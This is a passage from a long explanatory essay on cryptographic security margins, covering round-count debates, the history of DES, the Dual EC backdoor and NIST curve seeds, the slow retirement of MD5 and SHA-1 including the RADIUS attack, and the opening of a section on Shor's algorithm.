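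Some designers have followed his advice. Aumasson (2022) reports in *Too much crypto™ II* that eight-round ChaCha had gained popularity. The newer hash function BLAKE3, which he co-designed, uses a seven-round version of BLAKE2. He expected official standards to stay the same.

His position also has a security argument, supplied by Bernstein, that people who find a secure function too slow may use a weak one or none. Until 2019, Google let makers of cheap Android phones skip storage encryption because AES was too slow on them. On one common processor, AES decrypted 20 megabytes a second, while a method built on 12-round ChaCha decrypted 112. Google introduced that method and began encrypting those phones too. Bernstein also complains that NIST's rules made SHA-3 slow by forcing it to aim for a pointless 512-bit security level.

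### The case for keeping wide margins

Even so, Bernstein recommends 20 rounds for Salsa20, ChaCha's close predecessor. He offered shorter versions only for users "who value speed more highly than confidence". In 2008 the European project eSTREAM selected the 12-round version because its security margin looked comfortable.

Extra rounds do little harm in most uses. Dropping one round of AES-128 would make it about a tenth faster, and few people would notice. Choosing too few rounds is a worse mistake than choosing too many. Unneeded rounds use some time and battery, but a repair to a broken cipher comes too late for traffic that an attacker has already recorded. The repair would be slow even for new data, because many processors have AES built into the hardware.

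The main reason for a margin is to guard against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and past attacks are a poor guide to those. Some of Aumasson's own examples point to the risk of a small margin. The designers of Kravatte, a fast relative of SHA-3, chose six rounds for some parts and four for others, and other cryptographers soon found attacks that appeared to beat its claimed 128 bits of security. In 2015, a new technique broke MISTY1, an international standard with a 128-bit key, in theory, and a later version of the attack takes 2^70 steps. That attack needs every possible block encrypted under the same key, so Aumasson considers it harmless in practice. But with more rounds, the cipher would probably not have lost 58 bits of security.

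Aumasson answers that some kinds of attack work against any number of rounds, so adding rounds doesn't stop every attack. He also limits his proposal to a handful of designs that many people have attacked for a long time, which excludes Kravatte and would exclude LEA. He believes the productive ideas for attacking the designs he includes have mostly run out. In his 2026 essay *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, he extends this argument to AI. He argues that ciphers have no tidy mathematical structure to reason about, and that people have already explored the differential attacks thoroughly. He finds it more telling that the Anthropic model found nothing better against AES than that it found something at all.

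Since 2020, no published attack that he would count has reached any of his proposed numbers of rounds, so his proposals have held so far. But he said in his talk that attacks "don't really get better", and then the work needed to break seven-round ChaCha, one round short of his proposal, fell from 2^235, his figure for 2019, to 2^148. The AES attack also exploits the algebraic formula behind the S-box, which is the sort of structure he says ciphers lack. Outsiders also can't count attacks that stay secret. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the two companies said that unreleased models had found the weaknesses behind a warning from the US National Security Agency, and that they would not publish their methods.

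The dispute matters for ChaCha and SHA-3, where the proposed versions run more than twice as fast, but hardly for AES, where the saving is very small. Google's choice of 12 rounds for phones is a reasonable compromise because it removes much of the excess and still leaves about 40 per cent of the rounds unbroken.

### How far competitions reduce the risk

All these margins depend on capable people having looked for attacks, and competitions are the main way to get them to do so. Bernstein objects that when an algorithm fails, cryptographers blame the algorithm and keep using the process that selected it. He doesn't think competitions are a bad idea, and he ran one, CAESAR.

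Bernstein documents the pressure for speed most fully. Because speed is easier to measure than security, close decisions tend to go to the faster design, as when Rijndael was chosen over Serpent. He doubts that users benefit much from the extra speed. One paper on post-quantum signatures assumed that websites can't accept a few hundred milliseconds of delay, based on a report by the web company Akamai that linked a delay of 100 milliseconds to a loss of up to 7 per cent of sales. Bernstein found that, in Akamai's own graphs, pages that loaded in 1.1 seconds led to a purchase about half as often as pages that took 1.8 seconds. By the same reasoning, slowing a site down would increase sales.

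Analysts' time is also scarce, and a competition spreads it across dozens of entries. When NIST picked Keccak, it acknowledged that Keccak had been analyzed in less depth than three of the other finalists, BLAKE, Grøstl and Skein. Entries that drop out early get much less analysis. A design can therefore go unbroken for years simply because no competent analyst has spent a month on it, and the number of unbroken rounds doesn't show whether a design withstood serious attack or was barely studied.

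Fluri and colleagues have now measured some of this neglect. They gave five AI models 142 designs for which they could find no practical attack, nearly all from NIST's competitions. Each model broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Two models independently found how to recover the whole 128-bit key of SpoC, an entrant in a competition for small-device cryptography, using only two queries. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had noticed the flaw before. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) calls these results early but worth watching.

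Fluri and colleagues suggest using such models to attack candidates before anyone adopts them. This would ease the shortage of people who can find attacks, but people who can check them would still be scarce for now. An attack that is practical to run, like the one on LEA, can be confirmed by running it. But while the model found the attack on seven-round AES in about a week, two researchers, neither of them a specialist, needed nearly a month to be confident that it was right.

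## DES: how a 56-bit key held up

DES had two separate security margins, one in the length of its key and one in the design of its rounds. People argued about both from the start and attacked both for decades.

### From Lucifer to a federal standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that without encryption, a thief who tapped the line could copy the message authorising a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. The team built on Lucifer, a family of ciphers that Horst Feistel had developed at IBM.

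The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), as NIST was then called, wanted a standard cipher for unclassified government data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was the obvious designer, but it feared that people who learned to attack a public NSA cipher might then be able to attack its secret ones (Landau 2000, *Standing the Test of Time*). NBS asked the public for proposals instead. Its first call, in 1973, drew few responses. IBM submitted a cipher in response to the second in 1974, and NBS asked the NSA to evaluate it. NBS published the design for comment in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977.

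By then the key had shrunk from the 128 bits of one published version of Lucifer. IBM first planned a 64-bit key for its submission. Landau reports that IBM said it settled on 56 because its engineers wanted the other eight bits for error checking. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concludes that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". It also concludes that the agency helped indirectly with the S-boxes, the cipher's substitution tables, but did not tamper with the design. NSA historian Thomas Johnson later wrote in an internal history that the agency had pushed for 48 bits and that 56 was a compromise. The EFF machine described below would have found a 48-bit key in about 25 minutes. Given the NSA's involvement, error checking was at most part of the reason for the shorter key.

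### The argument over a $20 million machine

Whitfield Diffie read the proposed standard in 1975 and thought the key was too short. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls a first estimate of $650 million for a machine that would break DES in a week. After Martin Hellman joined in, the estimate fell to $20 million for a machine that would take a day. Diffie presented the design at an NBS workshop in August 1976, and he and Hellman published the estimate in 1977.

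Diffie and Hellman's machine would have a million special chips, each testing a key every microsecond. Together they would try all 2^56 keys in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 hours on average. Diffie and Hellman put the cost at about $5,000 for each key found, which implies the machine would run for four to five years. They expected the cost to fall to $50 within ten years.

The engineers at the workshop doubted that anyone could buy such chips. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) estimates that a DES chip made with the technology of the day would take 40 microseconds per key. Faster chips existed, but none that were also cheap, dense and low-power. The participants estimated that their own million-chip machine would cost $72 million and have a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working by 1990. It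 would draw 12 megawatts with cooling, compared with Diffie's estimate of 0.4. NBS concluded that a machine able to search all the keys in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990. Its officials also said that a search with their existing equipment would take 17,000 years, but that figure was for a single test unit and had little bearing on an attacker with a million chips.

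One of the other designs in the same report would cost $13.5 million, be ready in 1982 and search every key in three months. The participants gave it a 60 per cent chance of success. The conclusion about 1990 therefore held only for an attacker who needed the key within a day. Anyone seeking data that stayed valuable for a few months could have started much sooner.

Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits. Diffie told the workshop that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. Engineers from Collins Radio, which was building DES hardware, replied that the cipher already nearly filled a chip and that a more complex one might have to wait two years. A two-year delay would have been worth accepting, since the standard stayed in force for 28 years.

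### How the key was finally searched

NBS renewed DES in 1983 and 1988. Before the 1988 renewal, the NSA wanted to stop endorsing DES and offered secret ciphers in sealed chips instead. Banks objected because they had invested heavily in DES. NIST renewed DES again in 1993, the year of Wiener's $1 million design.

In January 1997 the company RSA Data Security offered a prize for finding a DES key. A loose group of volunteers across the internet won it within five months, after searching a quarter of the keys. When the company repeated the contest in 1998, another group searched 85 per cent of the keys and won in 39 days, working more than ten times as fast as the first. As Diffie points out, an attacker can't use this method in secret, because thousands of strangers have to help.

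The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) then built a machine that a spy could have used. It wanted to disprove US officials' public claims that breaking DES would cost far more than cryptographers believed. *DES Key Search Project* lists Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies as EFF's partners. The project cost under $250,000, including about $130,000 for parts. In July 1998 the machine found a key in 56 hours. The search was a little lucky, since it had covered only about a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 the machine and about 100,000 networked PCs together found another key in 22 hours.

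Later in 1999 NIST renewed DES for the last time, for use only in older systems, and it withdrew the standard in 2005, eight years after volunteers first broke DES in public. Diffie had written in the foreword that "cryptosystems have nine lives", and so he predicted that people with money invested in DES equipment would convince themselves it was adequate.

The next table compares the predictions with later designs and machines. The cost per key is calculated by spreading the price over five years of continuous searching, excluding electricity.

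| Design or machine | Price | Average time per key | Cost per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | $20 million | 10 hours | $4,600 |
| NBS workshop's design for 1990 | $72 million | 10 hours | $16,000 |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $80 |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | $250,000 | 4.5 days | $600 |
| COPACOBANA, 2006 | $10,000 | 9 days | $50 |

The critics were too pessimistic about DES. They expected the cost of finding a key to fall to $50 by 1987, but Wiener's 1993 design would still have cost slightly more per key, and nobody is publicly known to have built it. Diffie's 1980 estimate of the cost per key was twelve times the 1977 estimate. NBS was too optimistic, since Wiener's cost per key was about 1/200 of what its workshop had expected for 1990. When both estimates are adjusted to 1993 using Moore's law, Diffie and Hellman's is too low by a factor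 of about 28 and the workshop's is too high by a factor of about 50, which are errors of five or six bits of key.

A 128-bit key would have remained safe despite either error, by a wide margin, while a 56-bit key was safe only if NBS was right about the cost and users replaced DES in time. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years. That was a fair judgement for attacks by a business rival, against whom the key arguably lasted twice as long, but it was a poor basis for a standard that banks would build into equipment all over the world. An intelligence agency with tens of millions to spend could probably have searched for keys at some point in the 1980s.

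### Why the internal design lasted

DES encrypts a 64-bit block in 16 rounds. Each round takes half the block, combines it with 48 bits of key and passes the result through eight S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The output then changes the other half of the block.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which follows differences between pairs of inputs, as the last section described for AES. It works on DES because each round mixes in the key by flipping certain bits of the data. Both members of a pair get the same flips, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the key until it reaches an S-box. There it can turn into several output differences, some more common than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, while an even spread would give 2 pairs for each output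 difference.

As with AES, every S-box that a difference passes through makes the attacker's prediction less likely to hold, so IBM's designers chose S-boxes and wiring that would spread any difference widely. For example, if two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs must differ in at least two, which then affect different S-boxes in the next round. The best pattern Biham and Shamir found passes through three neighbouring S-boxes in every other round, and holds in each of those rounds with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Their attack on full DES must follow the pattern through 12 rounds. The difference passes through S-boxes in six of them, so the prediction holds about once in 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, tries.

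The attacker therefore needs about 2^47 blocks that they have chosen, encrypted under the target's key. That is more than a petabyte of data, and a device encrypting a million blocks a second would take about four and a half years to produce it. Brute force takes 2^56 steps but needs very little data, and the attacker can run it on their own hardware.

Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, from 1993, needs less. It uses equations between bits of the message, the encrypted text and the key that hold slightly more or slightly less than half the time. For DES, the best equations differ from one half by about one part in two million, and detecting that bias takes about 2^43 blocks, or 70 terabytes. The attacker has to know the messages but doesn't have to choose them. Matsui carried out the attack in 1994 with 12 workstations in 50 days, most of which he spent encrypting the test data. No user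 of DES was likely to encrypt that much data under one key and let an attacker see both the messages and their encryptions.

Coppersmith disclosed in 1994 that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis, which they called the "T attack", by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. They kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, because the method worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have given away an advantage the United States held. They had not fully foreseen linear cryptanalysis. They required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a simple sum of input bits, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, they had no such rule for combinations of output bits, which Matsui's linear attack also uses.

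After more than 25 years of public analysis, brute force was still the only practical way to break DES, and Landau attributes its defeat to faster, cheaper chips. But the design was only strong enough for a 56-bit key. If NBS had lengthened the key to 128 bits and changed nothing else, attacks that need 2^43 or 2^47 blocks would have counted as serious breaks. A cipher with 128-bit security would also have needed more rounds or larger S-boxes, both of which Coppersmith recommended for future designs.

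### Triple DES and its 64-bit blocks

Banks could not replace all their DES equipment at once, so they looked for a way to use it with a longer key. Encrypting twice with two keys barely helps. An attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under all 2^56 possible first keys, decrypt the ciphertext under all 2^56 possible second keys, and look for a match between the two lists. That takes about 2^57 steps instead of 2^112, although storing one of the lists would take more than half an exabyte.

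Triple DES encrypts with one key, decrypts with a second and encrypts again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES, so new equipment could communicate with old. With three different keys, a meet-in-the-middle attack takes about 2^112 steps, which is why NIST rates Triple DES at 112 bits of security.

But Triple DES kept the 64-bit block. Long messages are usually encrypted so that each block depends on the one before. If two encrypted blocks under the same key match, an eavesdropper can work out exactly how two pieces of the original message differ. By the birthday bound, a match becomes likely after about 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes. Sending that much would have taken a 1970s cash machine seven years on a line carrying 1,200 bits a second, but it takes less than five minutes on a gigabit connection.

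Coppersmith noted in 1994 that the block size would become the limiting factor once people encrypted three times. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed that this limit mattered in practice. They made a browser repeatedly send the same secret login cookie over one encrypted connection, and recovered the cookie after capturing about 785 gigabytes of traffic in under two days. The attack did not require finding a key, so a longer key would not have prevented it.

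NIST responded in 2017 by limiting each set of three keys to 2^20 blocks, or only eight megabytes. It let US agencies encrypt with Triple DES until the end of 2023, 46 years after it adopted DES, and still lets them decrypt old data.

### Constants that nobody explained

The S-boxes of DES are tables of numbers, and for 17 years neither IBM nor the NSA explained how they had chosen them. NBS held a second workshop, on the cipher's mathematics, and its participants judged DES sound. Some complained, however, that they couldn't assess it fully because IBM wouldn't reveal all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to. Many people suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. They were wrong about the S-boxes, whose design IBM kept secret, according to Coppersmith, because of "the hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses". But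 outsiders had no way to know this, because a designer hiding a trapdoor would also have refused to explain the tables.

Suspicion was justified in the case of Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. Cryptographic software uses such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the output can find the keys. Dual EC has a secret internal number and two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. At each step it multiplies P by the internal number to get the next internal number, and multiplies Q by the same number to get the output, from which it removes 16 bits. If whoever chose the constants made P a known multiple of Q, they could take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and multiply the resulting points by the same factor to find the next internal number. They could then predict all later output.

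Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. Nobody could prove that the NSA, which had supplied the constants, knew the multiple. But in September 2013, news reports based on leaked documents described a $250-million-a-year NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) notes that the reports gave Dual EC as an example of a standard with an NSA backdoor. NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and later removed it from the standard.

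Someone else can also take over a backdoor of this kind. Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own Q. In 2012 an intruder changed the firewall software to use a different Q, which would have let whoever chose it read the traffic that the firewalls encrypted. Juniper did not announce the intrusion until late 2015.

Dual EC led people to look harder at other numbers the NSA had supplied. In 2000 NIST published a group of standard elliptic curves, one of which, P-256, now protects a large share of web connections. The NSA had generated each curve by hashing a 160-bit number called a seed, and supplied the seeds without explanation. Hashing prevents anyone from picking a particular curve, but the agency could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, judged this implausible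 because other researchers would have had to miss the weakness for more than 15 years. Bernstein and Lange later described how it could have worked if the agency had about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed.

The accepted story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the exact words. In 2023, cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offered $12,288 for the hashed sentences. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in less than half an hour. The answer was just timestamps, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

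The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from sentences. Someone started the generator from the computer's clock and tried its output, 20 bytes at a time, until a string gave a valid curve. The run that produced the seed for P-256 began on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC, and the seed was the 1,842nd string. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirms the result with a separate program.

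This leaves far less room for a trick. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so even if the NSA could choose any starting time in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 valid curves from each, it had only about 2^30 options. Valsorda concludes that this completely rules out Bernstein and Lange's method. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, still considers the old suspicion reasonable, given what the agency did with Dual EC.

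The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. Valsorda found no convincing reason why the others are missing, though a bug in the 1997 software is one possibility. Even with only 30 bits of freedom, the agency could still have searched for a weakness that affects one curve in a billion. But anyone else could find examples of a weakness that common by generating curves at random, and nobody has reported one in more than 25 years.

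## MD5 and SHA-1: how broken hash functions stayed in use

Researchers broke the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 by finding ways to produce collisions with far less work than brute force, whereas DES became insecure because computers got faster. Researchers had warned about both hash functions years before anyone could carry out an attack, and many organisations kept using them for years afterwards.

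### What a collision does to a signature

A signature covers only a document's fingerprint, so if two documents have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The most useful documents to forge this way are certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it receives a certificate stating that a public key belongs to that bank. A company called a certificate authority has signed the certificate, and every browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. An authority can also sign a certificate that makes its holder an authority. Anyone who forges one of those can issue certificates for any website.

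In the simplest collisions, the two documents start identically and differ only in a stretch of random-looking data. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker first picks two different beginnings, such as the names of two companies, and then computes data that makes the fingerprints match. This takes more work but is much more useful for fraud.

### MD5's short fingerprint

Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991 with a 128-bit fingerprint. By the birthday bound, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^64 hashes. In 1994 Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener estimated that a $10 million machine could do it in 24 days. At that rate, an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend, as described in the 1996 report on key lengths, would have needed about 19 hours.

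The Lenstra–Verheul formula estimates how many bits of security business needs in a given year, starting from what was adequate in 1982. It gives 63.7 bits for 1992 and 64.4 for 1993. MD5 has a 128-bit output, so a brute-force collision takes about 2^64 hashes. By that standard, MD5 was too weak for signatures by 1993, two years after Rivest designed it, even if no attack was faster than brute force. SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, has a 160-bit output, which raises the work to about 2^80 hashes.

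### Warnings about MD5, 1993 to 2007

MD5 begins with a fixed 128-bit value and updates it with each block of the input. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found collisions in the updating step with very little computing. Their collisions needed two different starting values, while the standard allows only one, so a forger could not use them.

Hans Dobbertin came closer in 1996, when he found two different blocks that collided from the same starting value, although that value still wasn't the one specified in the standard. The attack took about ten hours on a PC. He advised against using MD5 for signatures. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company Rivest had co-founded, told developers not to use MD5 in new products that depended on collisions being hard to find, but considered existing signatures safe. SHA-1 was already available as a replacement.

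In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues published collisions for the full MD5, which took about an hour to find on a large IBM server. Their attack removed almost all of MD5's 64-bit margin against collisions, and within four years an ordinary PC could find one in seconds.

These collisions were of the simplest kind, and researchers needed several more years to turn them into a convincing forgery. In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Wang and Benne de Weger made two certificates with the same MD5 hash, but both had to name the same owner. Marc Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger removed that limit in 2007 with the first chosen-prefix collision, which took 2,800 core-days. By 2009 improved methods had cut that to 39 core-hours.

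### The forged certificate authority

In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) tested whether real certificate authorities were vulnerable by collecting about 30,000 certificates from authorities that the Firefox browser accepted. About 9,000 used MD5, and one brand, RapidSSL, had issued 97 per cent of those. Six authorities had signed certificates with MD5 in 2008, four years after Wang's collisions.

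The researchers bought ordinary website certificates from RapidSSL, whose automated system issued certificates with predictable contents. On the fourth weekend of trying, they received one whose signature was also valid for a forged certificate that made them a certificate authority. Each attempt took about 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, followed by up to ten hours on a PC. The certificates cost $657 in total. To prevent misuse, the team gave the forged certificate an expiry date in 2004.

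A criminal with such a certificate could have impersonated any website. Even a bank that had switched its own certificate to a stronger hash function was at risk as long as browsers accepted MD5 signatures from any authority.

VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for that brand as soon as the team announced its result. The US government's computer emergency team called MD5 "cryptographically broken and unsuitable for further use". Many other certificate authorities used random serial numbers, which would have blocked the attack, but Sotirov and colleagues suspected they did so for unrelated reasons.

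### Flame

In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had found Flame, an espionage program, on computers mostly in the Middle East. It spread across local networks by posing as a Windows update, with a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Its makers had forged the certificate with an MD5 collision.

Microsoft publicly warned about MD5 in December 2008, but one of its own licensing services was still signing certificates with MD5 in February 2010, when the attackers obtained the certificate they needed. Nobody has disclosed what the forgery cost, but the 2008 project suggests that a university laboratory could have afforded the computing.

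When Stevens examined the forged certificate, he found that the attackers had used a chosen-prefix method different from every published one, which meant that someone had been doing advanced research on MD5 in secret.

### RADIUS, 2024 to 2026

RADIUS is a protocol from the early 1990s that routers, firewalls and company networks use to check logins with a central server. The server's reply includes an MD5 fingerprint computed from the reply's contents and a secret that the server shares with the device. In 2024, *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful*, by Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, showed that an attacker who can intercept this traffic can turn a refusal into an acceptance without knowing the secret.

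Researchers computed the collision needed for the attack in under five minutes, mostly on processors that were seven to ten years old. Renting more computing power than they had would have cost about $50 an hour. Many devices wait only 30 or 60 seconds for a reply, but the researchers expected specialised hardware to make the attack tens to hundreds of times faster, so they advised against relying on shorter waiting times as a defence.

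DeKok (2026), in *A Review of RADIUS Security and Privacy*, puts the computing cost of one forgery at less than $100. DeKok, who leads development of FreeRADIUS, the most widely used RADIUS software, also lists the missed chances to prevent the attack. Members of the protocol's working group discussed the weakness of MD5 in 1996. In 2000 they added a stronger check but made it optional. A 2007 document suggested that servers require the check, but only one server seems to have done so. In 2011 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, declared MD5 unacceptable wherever collisions matter.

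In 2023 DeKok wrote that the absence of such attacks was a credit to the design of RADIUS. Goldberg and colleagues think a lack of published attacks on a protocol that uses MD5 more likely means that few cryptanalysts have looked for them.

*RADIUS/1.1* (DeKok, 2025) defines an experimental version of RADIUS that does not use MD5. It works only inside an encrypted connection and leaves the older, unencrypted form unchanged. *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (DeKok, 2026) proposes to forbid the unencrypted form outside secure networks. That proposal was still a draft in July 2026, and DeKok expects the unencrypted form to remain in wide use for many years.

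### SHA-1

SHA-1 weakened more gradually. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed about 2^69 hashes, compared with 2^80 for brute force. It was 2,000 times faster but still took more computing power than researchers had. By 2007 a group in Graz had lowered the estimate to less than 2^61 and asked volunteers to lend their computers. After a year and a half they had completed less than a tenth of the search.

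In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel forecast the cost of finding a SHA-1 collision, based on the best attack then known and the falling price of computing. He estimated about $2.8 million that year, $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021.

Researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017: two different PDF files with the same hash. Finding it took about 2^63 hash computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor core plus 110 years on a single GPU. The researchers estimated that the most expensive stage would cost about $110,000 at the cheapest rental prices.

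In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, meaning two messages that have the same hash even though they start with different text chosen in advance. They spent about $75,000 to run 900 GPUs for two months, and estimated that repeating the work would cost $45,000, or $11,000 for a simple collision. They used the collision to make two keys for PGP, an email encryption system. The keys had different owners' names, but the data to be signed for each had the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature certifying one key was also valid for the other.

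Walker's trend was too high by a factor of about 2.5 in 2017 and 6 in 2020, an error of less than three bits. SHA-1's remaining time was fairly easy to forecast once the 2005 attack was public. MD5's margin disappeared in a single step, so no similar forecast was possible.

In March 2006, NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use the newer SHA-2 family for them after 2010 (NIST, 2022). But it did not disallow SHA-1 for most signatures until 2013, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). In December 2022, NIST announced that it would withdraw SHA-1 for every purpose by 31 December 2030. Agencies may still need it after that to handle data they protected earlier.

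### How long the delays were

The table's starting points are Dobbertin's result for MD5 and the 2005 attack for SHA-1, because each led to public advice to stop using the function for new signatures.

| Event | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1996 | 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004, 8 years after the warning | 2017, 12 years after the warning |
| First realistic forgery shown | 2008, 12 years after the warning | 2020, 15 years after the warning |
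| Authorities stop using it for web certificates | Early 2009, over 4 years after the first collision | By January 2017, weeks before the first collision |
| End of remaining uses | No date; RADIUS still uses it 22 years after the first collision | Planned for the end of 2030, nearly 14 years after the first collision |

For both functions, users had at least eight years between the warning and the first collision, enough time to replace the function in almost any product. Certificate authorities replaced SHA-1 in web certificates shortly before its first collision, but they were still using MD5 years after collisions in it had been found.

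### What attackers still can't do

A collision requires the attacker to prepare both documents. Matching an existing fingerprint, such as one from a contract someone signed last year, is far harder. The best published method for finding an input with a given MD5 fingerprint, from 2009, takes about 2^123.4 steps, compared with 2^128 for brute force. At the Bitcoin network's 2020 speed, those 2^123.4 steps would take about six billion years. No published method for the full SHA-1 is meaningfully faster than brute force.

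For this reason, Sotirov and colleagues told websites with legitimate MD5 certificates they didn't need to do anything. The conference where they presented the forgery offered MD5 fingerprints for checking downloads of the video. An outsider could not have made a fake video with a matching fingerprint, although the organisers could have prepared two versions with the same fingerprint in advance.

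HMAC, a way of hashing a message together with a secret key, also survives collision attacks. Mihir Bellare proved that its security doesn't depend on collisions being hard to find, and nobody has published a practical way to forge HMAC-MD5 codes. The short-term repair for the 2024 attack on RADIUS still relies on MD5, because it uses the optional HMAC-MD5 check added to the protocol in 2000. NIST likewise kept allowing SHA-1 in HMAC after telling agencies to stop using it for signatures.

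None of this protects an input that is easy to guess. DeKok estimates that one high-end GPU can try every eight-character RADIUS secret drawn from a set of 64 characters in about 90 minutes. A stronger hash function would have the same problem if it were equally fast.

It is not always obvious which security property a system needs from its hash function. An attacker can use collisions to forge RADIUS replies, although the secret hashed with each reply, which the attacker doesn't know, seemed to prevent this. The attacker inserts data into the login request that the server must copy into its reply, and this gives enough control over the hashed text. An organisation that keeps a broken hash function because its own use seems safe may be relying on an analysis that nobody has done carefully.

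### Why removal took so long

RapidSSL's quick response suggests that technical difficulty had not caused the delay. A forged certificate would mainly have harmed other companies' customers, so RapidSSL had little reason to act until someone embarrassed it in public. DeKok similarly complains that organisations that insist on keeping insecure versions of RADIUS pass their costs on to everyone else.

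Compatibility was a more serious obstacle for RADIUS itself. The protocol lacks cryptographic agility, the ability to replace an algorithm easily. Devices have no way to agree on another hash function, so a device that switched to SHA-256 could no longer communicate with the rest.

Adding the stronger check as an option did not solve this. An attacker can delete the check from a login request unless the server requires it, and a server that requires it will reject older devices that don't send it. The working group made the check optional in 2000 to avoid shutting out those devices. DeKok says the problem is much worse now because there are many more old devices.

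Old devices also delayed the end of SHA-1. In December 2015 Facebook estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of browsers in use could not handle its replacement, SHA-256. Most were on older phones in poorer countries, and their owners would have lost access to secure websites.

It was also unclear who was responsible for fixing RADIUS. Nearly all RADIUS servers derive from five pieces of software, but the researchers and the emergency response team they worked with had to notify 86 vendors that might be affected. Goldberg and colleagues observe that a small number of dedicated people maintain vital parts of the internet largely as "a labor of love", and that universities may discourage academics from doing this kind of practical work.

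Browser makers had much more control over web certificates than any company has over the makers and owners of RADIUS equipment. In 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates from websites in 2017, and in 2014 Google began adding warnings to its Chrome browser. Certificate authorities had to follow, because nobody would buy a certificate that browsers rejected. SecurityWeek reports that they had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2017.

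## Planning for quantum computers that do not yet exist

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published an algorithm that would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography on a large enough quantum computer. Users of these systems have therefore had far more warning than users of MD5 and SHA-1, who had at least eight years between the first serious warning and the first collision. Nobody has built such a computer, so planners have to decide how much to spend on a threat whose date they don't know.

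### What Shor's algorithm does

Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding how often a pattern repeats. To factor 21, for example, we can divide successive powers of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the same six repeat. The sixth power, 64, leaves a remainder of 1. Since 64 is 8², the squares of 8 and 1 leave the same remainder, and the method from Rabin's proof finds the factors. The number 21 divides (8 − 1)(8 + 1), or 7 × 9, where 7 shares the factor 7 with 21 and 9 shares the factor 3. If powers of 2 don't work for some number, powers of another number usually will.

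For a 2,048-bit RSA number, the length of the pattern is a number with hundreds of digits. An ordinary computer can calculate any one remainder quickly, but it can't step through the whole pattern, and nobody knows a good shortcut.

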